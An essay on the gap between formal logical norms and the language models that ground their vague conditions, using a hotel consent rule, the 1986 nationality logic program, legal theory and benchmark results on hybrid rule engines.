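# The predicate grounding gap between formal norms and language-model perception

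## What does a language model do when an agent follows a formal norm?

A formal norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission written in a logical language, so that a computer program can work out what follows from it in a given case. A norm base is a set of such norms. Researchers have written norm bases for tax law, citizenship law and data protection law, and some now attach them to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads messages, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Formal norms are attractive because they are exact. Once every condition in a norm is marked true or false, the conclusion follows by fixed steps that anyone can check.

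Grounding means deciding whether a condition holds in an actual situation. When an agent applies a formal norm, a language model usually does the grounding by reading something like an email or a customer file. It has to judge terms such as "personal data", "harm" and "consent", which have no sharp boundaries. The grounding gap is the difference between how exact the norm is and how reliably its conditions are grounded.

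### One rule, three steps

A company might tell its agent not to pass personal data to a third party without the person's consent. Written as a rule, this norm has one conclusion and three conditions.

> The agent must not send *d* to *r*
> if *d* is personal data about a person *p*,
> and *r* is a third party,
> and *p* has not consented to *r* receiving *d*.

In symbols:

PersonalData(*d*, *p*) ∧ ThirdParty(*r*, *p*) ∧ ¬Consent(*p*, *d*, *r*) → Forbidden(send(*d*, *r*))

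Each condition uses a predicate, a term that is true or false of a thing or situation. "Third party" here means anyone other than *p* and the company.

Suppose the agent works for a hotel, and a marketing firm writes to ask for the phone numbers of last month's guests. One of them, Anna Berg, ticked "no" on her registration form beside the question about sharing her details. Let *d* be Anna's name and number, *r* the firm and *p* Anna. All three conditions are true, and the rule holds for every *d*, *r* and *p*, so the agent must not send the number. Had Anna ticked "yes", the third condition would be false, and the rule would neither forbid nor permit sending it. To derive a permission, the norm base needs a further rule, for instance that whatever no norm forbids is permitted. The prohibition follows in only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false conditions.

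Most of the work in this easy case happened before the deduction. Somebody first had to find the facts by opening the guest file, seeing the tick beside "no", and noticing who sent the request. They then had to match those facts to the norm's conditions, which lawyers call subsumption. A phone number stored next to a name counts as personal data, and a tick beside "no" counts as the absence of consent.

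German law students learn to write these steps out. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme in *BenGER*, a test of language models on German legal reasoning: stating the norm under examination, defining its terms, anchoring the facts under those terms, and giving the result. They note that the German word *Subsumtion* can mean the whole method or only the anchoring of facts; this section uses the narrow sense. They also warn that fluent prose can hide a missing subsumption step, which is a good reason to require a separate mark for every condition.

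Philosophers also have terms for this step. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that draws on the philosopher John Searle, separates regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid, from constitutive norms, under which one fact counts as another. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it. The data-sharing prohibition is regulative, and it has no effect on the hotel's agent until a tick on a form counts as a refusal.

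A hybrid system splits the steps between two programs. A language model grounds the conditions, usually by both finding the facts and subsuming them. A symbolic engine then does the deduction, using fixed rules of inference to derive conclusions from the norms and the given facts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a hybrid system for deciding which tool calls an agent may make under its user's consent. Its language model serves "solely as a perception frontend", and a solver for the rule language Datalog does all the reasoning about authorization.

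The language model passes the rule-checking program a small record in a fixed format. In *VEPA* (2026), a guardrail that checks an agent's actions against formal rules, a language model turns free text into fields with a fixed list of permitted values. For example, the sensitivity of a piece of data might be either "public" or "confidential". Any uncertainty about which value fits is lost before the rules apply. *Privacy in Action* (2025) has a model fill in a looser form, with entries for the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or context of sharing. This form is close to what the hotel's agent needs, but somebody must still decide whether the stated purpose amounts to consent.

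Some conditions can be checked without a language model. *NOMOS* (2026), for example, describes a gate that takes microseconds to check each proposed tool call against facts gathered only from real tool results and the user's turns, never from the agent's own claims. This works well for "the user has logged in", which a database records. It is harder to see how it would work for "the guest agreed to this use of her number" when the agreement is in an email. *NOMOS* also describes an error that perfect grounding would not have prevented, because the rule itself was wrong. Its raw extraction turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication.

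### The user of 1986

The division of labour is older than language models. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules have the form "A if B1 and B2 and …". The first clause of the Act became, roughly, "*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the U.K., on a date after the Act took effect, and a parent of *x* was then a British citizen or settled in the U.K." By December 1983, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

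The program reasoned backwards. To prove a conclusion, it tried to prove each of its conditions in turn, replacing each legal concept with the concepts that define it until it reached some that the Act leaves undefined. It could then look in stored data, compute an answer (for example, whether one date falls after another) or prompt the user for one. In a sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for Peter's date of birth, whether he was born in the U.K. and who his father is, then moves on to the father's citizenship. It confirms that Peter is a citizen and, on request, lists the rules it used.

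The questions in that session are about dates, places and parentage, which a user can mostly answer from documents. The Act also contains vague phrases such as "being a good character" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues took what they called the simplest approach, which was to assume that the vague condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They said explicitly that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general, though critics later faulted the program for leaving out interpretation.

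The choice of who answers the open questions is a matter of power as well as convenience. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, use the stock example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A program can ask the person at the gate, "Is your device a vehicle?" Alternatively, an engineer can add a rule beforehand, "*x* is a vehicle if *x* is a bicycle", so that the program asks only about bicycles. The engineer's rule is consistent, but it also keeps out a small child on a small bike, whom a park officer would probably have let through. Janeček and Sartor say the choice determines where "interpretive power" lies.

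In a hybrid system, the language model takes the user's place. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) keeps the structure of the 1986 program almost intact. It uses a hand-written version of the Dutch rules that let an insolvency practitioner undo a deal that a debtor made at the creditors' expense before going bankrupt. Instead of questioning a user, as the 1986 program did, it gets thirteen yes/no answers and two dates from language models that read a description of the case. Some of the answers are simple, such as whether the debtor performed the act, but others are harder, such as whether the deal prejudiced the creditors and whether the debtor knew or ought to have known that it would.

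A human user could phone Peter's mother or say that the question made no sense. A language model that replaces the user and must return one of two values from a fixed text can do neither, unless somebody builds in the option. But nobody could run an email agent that stopped to question a person about every message, so the choice is often between a model's answer and no norm base at all.

A symbolic engine is more reliable than a language model at deduction with nested exceptions, because it gets them right every time, given correct inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which revisits the nationality program forty years on, found that frontier models were correct on all 43 of its English-language scenarios with straightforward eligibility rules. It also found failures on rules with several nested levels of "unless". These failures appeared among eight models, though some models passed some of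 the test suites. The paper expects its accuracy figures to change as models improve.

### Open texture

Philosophers of language have long asked why the inputs resist a final definition. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts settle whether it applies. Waismann's example was gold. Chemists can define it precisely, yet a substance might turn up that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, and the definition would not settle whether it was gold. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness, as in "heap" or "pink", which a more exact rule can remove.

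The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the phrase in 1961 for legal rules, which have "a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt". A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates are in the penumbra. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart was describing something nearer to ordinary vagueness than to Waismann's idea. The difference matters for a classifier because a developer can collect Hart's penumbral cases, which already exist, and have people label them, whereas Waismann's are cases that nobody has thought of. For example, whoever wrote the hotel's form probably had no view on whether Anna consented if her own AI assistant filled it in and ticked "yes" without asking her.

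### Three sources of the gap

Open texture causes only some of the wrong or doubtful marks that reach a symbolic engine. Others are *classification errors*, wrong answers about a condition that a better model could have judged correctly from the same input. For example, the hotel's agent is about to send out a spreadsheet that has no name column but includes email addresses containing the guests' full names, and the model marks it "not personal data".

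When the problem is a *missing fact*, even perfect reading cannot prevent the error. Anna ticked "yes" at check-in but withdrew her consent by telephone the next morning, and the receptionist noted this on paper. The model sees the form but not the note, correctly reports the "yes", and the agent sends the number.

*Indeterminacy* remains even when no information is missing and nobody has misread anything. Anna agreed to let the hotel share her details "with partners who help us improve your stay", and the recipient sells travel insurance. Competent judges who knew all the facts could reasonably disagree about whether she consented to this disclosure.

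The remedies differ. Better training may reduce errors, and a wider search of the hotel's records may turn up the missing note, but someone with authority has to decide what counts as a partner who improves a stay.

All three occur in the test of the Dutch insolvency system. In one case a model's explanation mistakenly placed a 2005 transaction within one year of a 2009 bankruptcy order. The engine compared the two dates itself, so the error did not affect that comparison. In the same case all three models tested found it unproven that the debtor knew of the harm to creditors, and the system reached the wrong verdict. The court had treated the knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, which Boven and colleagues describe as hard to infer from the text the models received. In another case two models cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions on whether creditors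 had suffered prejudice. The court agreed with one of them, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible. Scoring against the court's decision would count the other model's answer as a mistake, so indeterminacy can easily be mistaken for classification error in test results.

Missing facts carry an extra danger because a symbolic engine has to do something when a mark is absent. Sergot and colleagues used the closed-world assumption, under which whatever is not known is false. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice for rules drawn from the European Union's data protection regulation, where a condition absent from the list of facts counts as not established. In the hotel example, if the file contains nothing about consent, the engine treats consent as not given and blocks the message,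 which protects Anna. But if the file contains nothing to establish that the data are personal, the engine treats them as not personal, and the message goes out, which exposes her. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use tools, avoids this problem by treating missing or malformed data as an error, distinct from "false", and allowing an action only if every relevant check runs without error.

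### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a system catches violations. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. Suppose the hotel's agent drafts 1,000 messages in a month, of which 50 would break the rule, and the system blocks 60, of which 45 are real violations. Precision is 45/60, or 75%. Recall is 45/50, or 90%. The system has blocked 15 harmless messages and let through five that disclose guests' data.

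Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. It is 98% in this example, but a system that blocked nothing would still score 95%, with a recall of zero.

Improving recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. Boven and colleagues compared two models on a preparatory task, marking which of 100 court judgments contained a ruling on each of three legal requirements. A model from Mistral reached a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.80, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.88 and 0.93. The researchers chose Mistral's model, partly because its weights are public and partly because a lawyer loses more by missing a relevant judgment than by reading an irrelevant one. A hotel might also favour recall for medical notes, but favour precision for restaurant bookings.

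A system can reach a tolerable rate of correct verdicts while grounding a single condition very poorly, so the two need to be measured separately. On ten hard cases, mostly from a law journal, the full insolvency system gave the right verdict in six or seven, depending on the model and on how many earlier judgments it retrieved. Its yes/no answers on whether the debtor or the other party knew of the harm were far worse, with precision between 0.07 and 0.16 and recall between 0.20 and 0.60. Ten cases are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to rank models.

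## Does writing a norm in logic remove vagueness or only move it?

The Dutch insolvency rules were exact, but the language models that supplied their facts were often wrong about who knew of the harm. A sceptic could conclude that writing the rules in logic achieved little, because the vague part of the law remains and a language model now handles it. This objection, the relocation argument, has three premises and a conclusion.

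1. A formal norm yields a conclusion only when its conditions have truth values.
2. The formalism does not fix when its terms apply to things in the world.
3. In a hybrid system, a learned model decides whether they apply.
4. So the system applies the norm no more exactly than the model classifies.

Legal theorists and software engineers made versions of this argument decades before language models existed. Most of them kept using logic anyway, which raises the question of what they thought the argument proved.

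### Two kinds of justification

A judge may reason that whoever damages a neighbour's fence must pay for it, that the defendant damaged the fence, and that the defendant must therefore pay. The deduction is valid, but the defendant can still dispute both premises. Alexy, in *Balancing and Subsumption*, distinguishes internal justification, which deduces a judgment from its premises, from external justification, which supports the premises themselves with any kind of argument that legal discourse admits. A symbolic engine supplies only internal justification. Alexy cites the Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski for the term "internal". For Wróblewski, external justification covered interpreting the norm and weighing the evidence, and it "could hardly be reduced to formal techniques" (quoted in Rodríguez 2024, *Legal Adjudication, Material Corecctness, and Moral Objectivity*).

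Rodríguez thinks that theorists who say easy cases need only internal justification confuse two senses of "justified". A conclusion may be justified because it follows from the premises, or because it follows from premises that are also correct. In the first sense, internal justification is enough for hard cases too. In the second, easy cases also need correct premises, and somebody needs a standard for calling a case easy. Anna's tick beside "no" looks like the easiest case in the hotel's files, but the conclusion still depends on the tick being hers and on the question being about this sort of sharing.

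In *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick further distinguished problems of interpretation, where people disagree about what the norm's words mean, from problems of classification, where they disagree about whether the established facts count as an instance of what the norm describes. Lawyers can often restate one as the other, for example by turning "did Anna consent to this?" into "does 'consent' cover agreement to unnamed partners?" The choice matters in a hybrid system because engineers can settle a question of interpretation once, in the norm base, while the model has to classify the facts again in every message. In *The nature of legal reasoning*, MacCormick later conceded that reviewers had made "sound and telling" criticisms of his attempt to translate legal argument into technical logic, but his distinction does not depend on that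 notation.

### Designations

Software engineers came to the problem through machines that did what their programmers specified and still failed. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The customer's requirement, *R*, is about the world: when someone presses a button, the lift should come. The computer can only read some sensors and switch a motor, so its specification, *S*, mentions nothing else. To connect the two, the engineer needs a set of assertions about the environment, *E*, and must show that the requirement follows from *E* and *S* together:

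*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

For the lift, *E* includes the fact that a floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. Zave, who developed this framework with Jackson, says that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

The hotel's agent fits the same scheme. *R* requires that no guest's personal data reach a third party without that guest's consent. *S* requires that the agent send nothing when the rule, applied to the marks it has, forbids sending. To derive *R* from *S*, the engineer has to assume in *E* that the language model's marks agree with the facts. The deduction is as valid as it was for the lift, and the grounding gap lies entirely in *E*.

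Every basic term in these descriptions needs what Zave and Jackson call a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on one of their papers, defines it as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Jackson's example is:

Mother(*x*, *y*) ≈ *x* is the genetic mother of *y*

Jackson calls the right-hand side a recognition rule. "The mother of *y*" would leave a reader unsure about adoptive mothers, and "the natural mother" would leave surrogate mothers unclear. Even "genetic mother" could fail if engineers one day combined the genes of several women in one child. He concludes that recognition rules are always imperfect and need only be good enough for the place and period in which the system will run. For example, "*b* is a bird" will do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

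Jackson then reaches almost the same conclusion as the relocation argument. Imperfect recognition introduces error between reality and its formal description, and this error limits how accurate the claim that a system meets its requirements can be. He advises engineers to choose as basic terms the few things that people can recognize most reliably and to define everything else from those, rather than concluding that formal description is pointless.

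Jackson also cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of what can happen without a clear designation. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had defined "shut" as a fact about the valve itself. A field named "consent" has the same defect if it records only whether a box was ticked.

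Some requirements cannot be met by any program because they depend on information the program doesn't receive. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so the customer needs different equipment. The hotel has the same problem when the receptionist records Anna's change of mind on paper. The note doesn't reach the program, so the hotel needs a different procedure at the front desk.

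### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether mathematically proving the warning program correct would have prevented the false alarm.

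Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows only that a program satisfies its specification, and people write both in terms of the same simplified model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program, the specification and the proof. He wanted computer scientists to call this result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, has since written that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

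Smith also observed that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but no theory of how models relate to the world. Machine learning has filled a small part of that gap, since developers can compare a classifier's outputs with people's labels on a sample of cases and estimate how often the two agree. The estimate is only as good as the labels and the sample. A sample of radar signals would have revealed the fault in 1960 only if someone had thought to include a moonrise.

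### Harnad's problem is about meaning

Readers who know the philosophy of AI may confuse this with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, not just to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

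The relocation argument concerns reliability, which neither requires nor guarantees a grasp of meaning. A smoke detector can be very reliable even though it attaches no meaning to "smoke". A hotel clerk who knows what "consent" means may still misread a form at the end of a long shift. So solving Harnad's problem would not close the grounding gap, and a system could close the gap for some conditions without solving it.

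### Where the premises bend

A norm can yield a conclusion before all its conditions have truth values. The nationality program of 1986, for example, can conclude "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", which is useful even with a condition left open. Sometimes a single condition also makes the others irrelevant. If Anna herself asks the hotel for the number it has on file, she is not a third party, so the rule does not forbid sending it, whatever she ticked. An unconditional conclusion still needs truth values for the conditions it depends on. An agent with a finished email usually needs an unconditional conclusion, because it will either send the email or hold it back.

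The formalism does not fix when its basic terms apply, but the norm base does define other terms, such as a parent as a mother or a father. The people who write a norm base also have to settle some open questions. Under the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the U.K. normally counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent. Sergot and colleagues had to decide the date from which the child is a citizen. They thought the wording, read together with their other rules, pointed to the date of birth, but they chose the date of discovery because nobody could be expected to know exactly when the child was born. They remarked that the rule would be easy to change.

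The program was therefore exact on a point where the Act was not explicit. The researchers had to settle that point to write the norm in logic, though logic did not help them decide how. A careful drafter could have removed the same uncertainty in English. Still, writing the norm in logic did remove it, so formalization does not always just move vagueness.

A system's designers can now choose, for each condition, whether a language model, a database lookup or a person decides if the terms apply. By contrast, Anderson (2001) told software students, as a matter of course, that a recognition rule needs a human to interpret it.

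The model decides how the system will treat Anna's tick, but not whether she consented. If it marks her refusal as consent, the agent will send her number and she will have a fair complaint. When a case falls in the penumbra, the model's yes or no also hides the vagueness from the rest of the system. Somewhere between "we share your details with Alpine Insurance" and "we share your details with friends of the hotel", the model's answer flips from consent to no consent, and rewording the form may change where. The classifier has drawn a sharp line that nobody chose and perhaps nobody could describe, so it is not quite accurate to say that the vagueness has moved into the classifier.

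### The quarrel over the nationality program

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, attacked the nationality program in his 1986 paper *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He suggested in the paper's abstract that the team at Imperial College London had "a muddled view of the legal process". The argument grew heated enough for *The Guardian* to cover it, and the journal that had published the paper distanced itself.

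Looking back on the affair in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, Leith (2010) mainly objects that people have to interpret legislation in a social context, and that the programmers had stripped it down to fit a formalism. He blames law schools for encouraging them, since lawyers of the time had learned from Hart to see law as a set of rules. This is a little unfair to Hart, who also wrote about the penumbra. Leith also objects that "if … then" in logic is a poor translation of "if" in English. This matters little for the program, because its derivations of citizenship rely only on the uncontroversial part of "if", which is that the conclusion holds when the conditions do.

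Marek Sergot replied in an essay on his colleague Robert Kowalski. Leith, who is hardly a neutral witness, reports that Sergot said he was wrong on most or all counts. The original article contains a more specific defence. Sergot and colleagues described the program as an experiment in whether Prolog could express legislation. They had picked an Act that was fairly self-contained and still had no case law in the summer of 1983. Its vague phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail. The group was investigating vagueness and case law separately. It also thought formal rules could help drafters find unintended ambiguities before a law comes into force, a use that requires no automated judge.

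This is a good answer to the charge that the program was a bad lawyer, because nobody had built it to be one, but it is a weaker answer on interpretation. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help, and the example of the abandoned infant shows that translating the Act could involve interpreting it. Leith cites Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to displace conventional programming languages, but programmers' choice of language is not evidence about whether a statute can be put into logic.

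Leith also dismisses supposedly working legal expert systems, saying they generally turned out to be little different from "a list of boxes to tick". But a person who has to tick a box marked "good character" at least knows that the question is open. A language model fills in the boxes itself, which makes the system far more useful than those Leith reviewed. It also makes his point about interpretation more pressing, because people may no longer notice that any interpretation took place.

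### Four conditions out of one

An obvious way to leave the model less to decide is to define the vague term. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a definition of consent in Article 4: a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Leaving out the last part, and writing *c* for Anna's answer on the form, a norm base could include the rule:

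FreelyGiven(*c*) ∧ Specific(*c*) ∧ Informed(*c*) ∧ Unambiguous(*c*) → Consent(*c*)

One condition has become four, and none of them is obviously less vague than "consent". In the travel insurer case, the questions are now whether Anna's agreement to sharing with unnamed "partners" was specific enough to include an insurer, and whether the hotel had told her enough. This is some progress, because the parties can identify what they disagree about.

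Each of the four can be broken down further. For example, Article 7 requires anyone assessing whether consent was free to take utmost account of whether the company made its service conditional on agreement to data use that the service did not need. So the norm base gains a condition about what data use a hotel booking needs. Lawyers could still argue at length over whether a discounted rate for loyalty scheme members needs the guest's purchase history.

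Jackson's paper explains when it is worth continuing to define terms. A definition is an abbreviation that a reader can always expand back into designated terms, so it adds no new connection to the world. A chain of definitions therefore makes a norm easier to apply only if it ends in terms that people or models recognize more reliably than the term at the start.

In Jackson's airline example, "flight" is a poor basic term because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight in two legs. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, and defines a trip as a take-off followed by the next landing of the same plane, so nobody has to judge what counts as a trip. But the definition is sharp partly because a trip is not quite the same thing as a flight. A refund rule written in terms of trips would leave out a passenger whose flight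 was cancelled, because no trip took place.

Parts of the GDPR's chain also end in concrete conditions. Recital 32, part of the regulation's preamble, rules out consent by pre-ticked box, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019. A program can check whether the hotel's web form loads with the box already ticked, without using a language model. The check rules out consent in one class of cases but doesn't decide the others. Sergot and colleagues had suggested a similar approach to vague terms, using rules of thumb drawn from past cases to replace a vague concept with concrete ones without covering every case.

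A chain can also end in somebody's decision. The nationality Act allows the Secretary of State, "in the special circumstances of a particular case", to extend a twelve-month limit to six years if he thinks fit. The programmers left "special circumstances" undefined and wrote a second rule with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it, which a civil servant can look up. The vague question remains, but Parliament gave the Secretary of State the job of answering it. A hotel could require a named employee to approve each recipient of guest data, which would replace a vague condition with a recorded fact.

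Every other chain of definitions ends with a person or a model applying a word that nobody has defined further. More definitions cannot change this, because they are also made of words. They can make the final word much easier to apply than the first, but for "freely given" they have so far done so only to a limited extent.

### Three replies

Defenders of formal norms can point out that many conditions are crisp. Smith himself accepted that modelling has its best prospects in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where people have already clearly defined the objects and their properties. Its prospects are much worse in conflict negotiations.

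Some experimental evidence supports the difference. Wachara Fungwacharakorn, May Myo Zin and Ken Satoh report a test in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal* (2025). They took eight factors that can count for or against a party in a trade-secret dispute, such as whether the defendant hired the plaintiff's key staff, and eight more for credit card applications. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each wrote 254 short cases per field, one for every combination of factors except those with none or all of them. The researchers then had the models label each factor as present or absent in a case. The models did best on concrete factors, especially those established by contracts, and worst on complex factors that depended on context. Short descriptions also led to more errors.

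The models are now well out of date, so the ranking matters more than the scores. The ranking also calls for caution, because the answer key was the list of factors given to the model that wrote each case, and some apparent misreadings may have been faults in the writing. Still, the result is what one would expect, and it means that the strength of the relocation argument depends on the condition. The argument barely applies to "the guest is over 18" when the hotel has a verified date of birth.

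Another reply is that isolating the vague question is itself a gain. Smith, a critic of correctness proofs, granted that attempting one makes people spell out their model and often exposes mistakes. Jackson thought that an engineer with written designations could no longer fall back on "it all depends on what you mean by X". In the hotel example, an auditor who sees "personal data: yes, third party: yes, consent: yes" in the log knows which document to open. If the agent had only written a paragraph explaining why the message seemed fine, the auditor might have to reconstruct the question before checking the answer. The gain depends on someone reading the log. If a "yes" goes straight from the model to the engine and the email leaves a second later, nobody has checked that answer before it takes effect.

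Human officials classify too, and Smith agrees with the defenders on this. People also reason from partial models, and he notes that nobody expects a person to be "correct" as a whole. We ask whether people are reliable, and we expect them to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. A soldier who blindly follows orders to commit an atrocity can be court-martialed. If the relocation argument refuted formal norms applied by a language model, it would also refute statutes applied by civil servants.

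The comparison with a civil servant is fair only up to a point. A civil servant has to give reasons, and a tribunal may overturn the decision. Civil servants also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model that misreads a phrase may misread it in every hotel that uses the model. These differences are reasons to want appeals and audits around a hybrid system, but not to remove the logic. For an agent that handles thousands of emails, the realistic alternative is often the same language model with the norm written in plain English in its instructions. That model would have to interpret the same vague terms and also do the deduction.

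### Which version survives

Writing a norm in logic can make its application more exact, so the strong version of the relocation argument, on which all the vagueness passes intact to the classifier, is false. Drafters settle some questions as they write a norm base, such as the date on which a foundling becomes a citizen. Some definitions end in facts that a program can look up. A symbolic engine also removes mistakes in deduction.

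On the weak version, a formal norm cannot guarantee a conclusion more reliable than the marks on which the conclusion depends. None of the replies counts against this, and Jackson's error factor and Wróblewski's external justification both support it. The word "guarantee" is necessary because, as Rodríguez points out, a valid argument can have false premises and a true conclusion. For example, the hotel's agent might wrongly mark an email address as not personal and so allow a message the guest had in fact agreed to. A system's verdicts can therefore be right more often than its individual marks, as they were in the Dutch test, but the logic does not ensure this.

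The weak version matters very little when a norm's conditions depend on dates of birth and login records, but it matters more when the condition is consent. A company that has proved its data-sharing rule free of contradictions still has to find out how often its agent interprets a guest's answer correctly.

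## What does a valid deduction guarantee when its inputs may be wrong?

Like any valid argument, a symbolic engine guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) calls this truth preservation. For the hotel's agent, the premises are the rule and the three marks. If the rule correctly states the hotel's norm, the data are personal, the recipient is a third party and the guest has not consented, then sending the message is forbidden.

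The guarantee also helps locate errors. When a working engine reaches a wrong conclusion, at least one of the rules or marks it used was wrong, so an investigator only has to check those. But the engine's output doesn't show whether its premises were true.

Permissions depend on more premises than prohibitions do. If the agent may send whatever no norm forbids, then "the agent may send this" is right only if the norm base contains every norm that applies. If the hotel's lawyers forgot a rule against sharing the details of guests under 16, the engine will validly derive the false conclusion that the agent may send a child's details to a tour operator.

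A language model writing a problem for a solver can also introduce premises, either facts or rules, that its source text does not support. *CPUNeSy* (2026) lists this as a common failure and describes a system for controlling what a model may add to a symbolic program's store of facts. In that system, a checker looks for support in the source before it admits a fact or rule. This should stop many unsupported premises, but it would not have helped Anna Berg when she withdrew her consent by telephone, because her "yes" was in the file and the source therefore supported the wrong mark.

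### What the engine adds

The guarantee is useful only if language models make deductive mistakes that an engine would prevent. *Confidently Wrong* tests this by removing the grounding step. Its 225 scenarios give the facts of each case as labelled fields, such as an applicant's age, together with the text of the rules. Language models must determine whether the applicant or claim qualifies. Two sets of scenarios cover requirements for British naturalization, a third uses an invented law on spacecraft crews, and the fourth uses an insurance clause modelled on real ones from the London market.

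The spacecraft law has the kind of rule that caused trouble. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (*A*). Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Pilots with 1,000 hours are exempt whatever their age or mission (*D*). So a pilot meets the requirement if:

*A* ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ *D*

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. Its seven mistakes were all wrongful rejections, including that of a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies under *D*. Most of the models tested seemed to treat that exemption as dependent on age. The researchers ran each of the seven scenarios ten times, and Opus failed all 70 runs, so voting among repeated answers would not have helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered all 68 scenarios correctly.

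The researchers then tried a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Opus's wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, including some with 499 hours. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The researchers tested only one such prompt systematically, so a better one may exist.

By April, Opus 4.6 was getting 67 of 68 right, under the same name and with the original prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had dropped from 62 to 60. On the insurance clause, GPT-5.4 had gone from 56 out of 58 to all 74 in an enlarged set. Nobody had announced a change to any of these models. The researchers responded with 20 harder insurance scenarios. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting and 20 when set to reason before answering.

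These results make a better case for stability than for a permanent gap in accuracy. Developers have since released stronger models, but later benchmarks describe related faults. *RuleWeaver* (2026) gives examples of models that identify the relevant facts but apply an exception backwards, or that apply each rule separately without carrying an intermediate conclusion to the next. *ArgGYM* (2026) has 1,440 problems in which some arguments defeat others. Models often recovered large parts of the structure without solving the whole task, and they became less reliable as the structures interacted.

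The engine in *Confidently Wrong* scored 225 out of 225 because the benchmark's answer key is the set of formal rules that the engine runs, as the paper acknowledges. All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine.

According to the paper, the engine guarantees only "correctness of execution given a correct specification". The system may have missed relevant legal text, or the formal rules may misrepresent the text it found. In the company's product, language models write those rules, and the main check on them is a set of test cases from human experts. The scenarios also supply every fact in a tidy field. By the paper's own account, a real system would have to extract the facts from documents and would make further errors in the process.

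One part of the study does include extraction, using 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the fields, then the engine drew the conclusion. This hybrid system was right in 900 cases, or 94.8%. On hearsay, where several conditions must all hold, it got 45 of 47 cases right, while Sonnet alone got 35.

On six randomly chosen tasks, the hybrid's lead over Sonnet alone was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Most of these tasks involve deciding whether a single clause or post belongs to a category, so the engine has almost nothing to deduce and passes on the model's yes or no. The hybrid got 46 of the 850 cases across the six tasks wrong (5.4%), even though its deductions contained no errors.

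### Three conditions at 95%

Suppose the hotel's model marks each of the three conditions correctly 95% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. In a real violation all three conditions are true, and the engine catches it only if the model marks all three correctly. If the errors are independent, the probability of a catch is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

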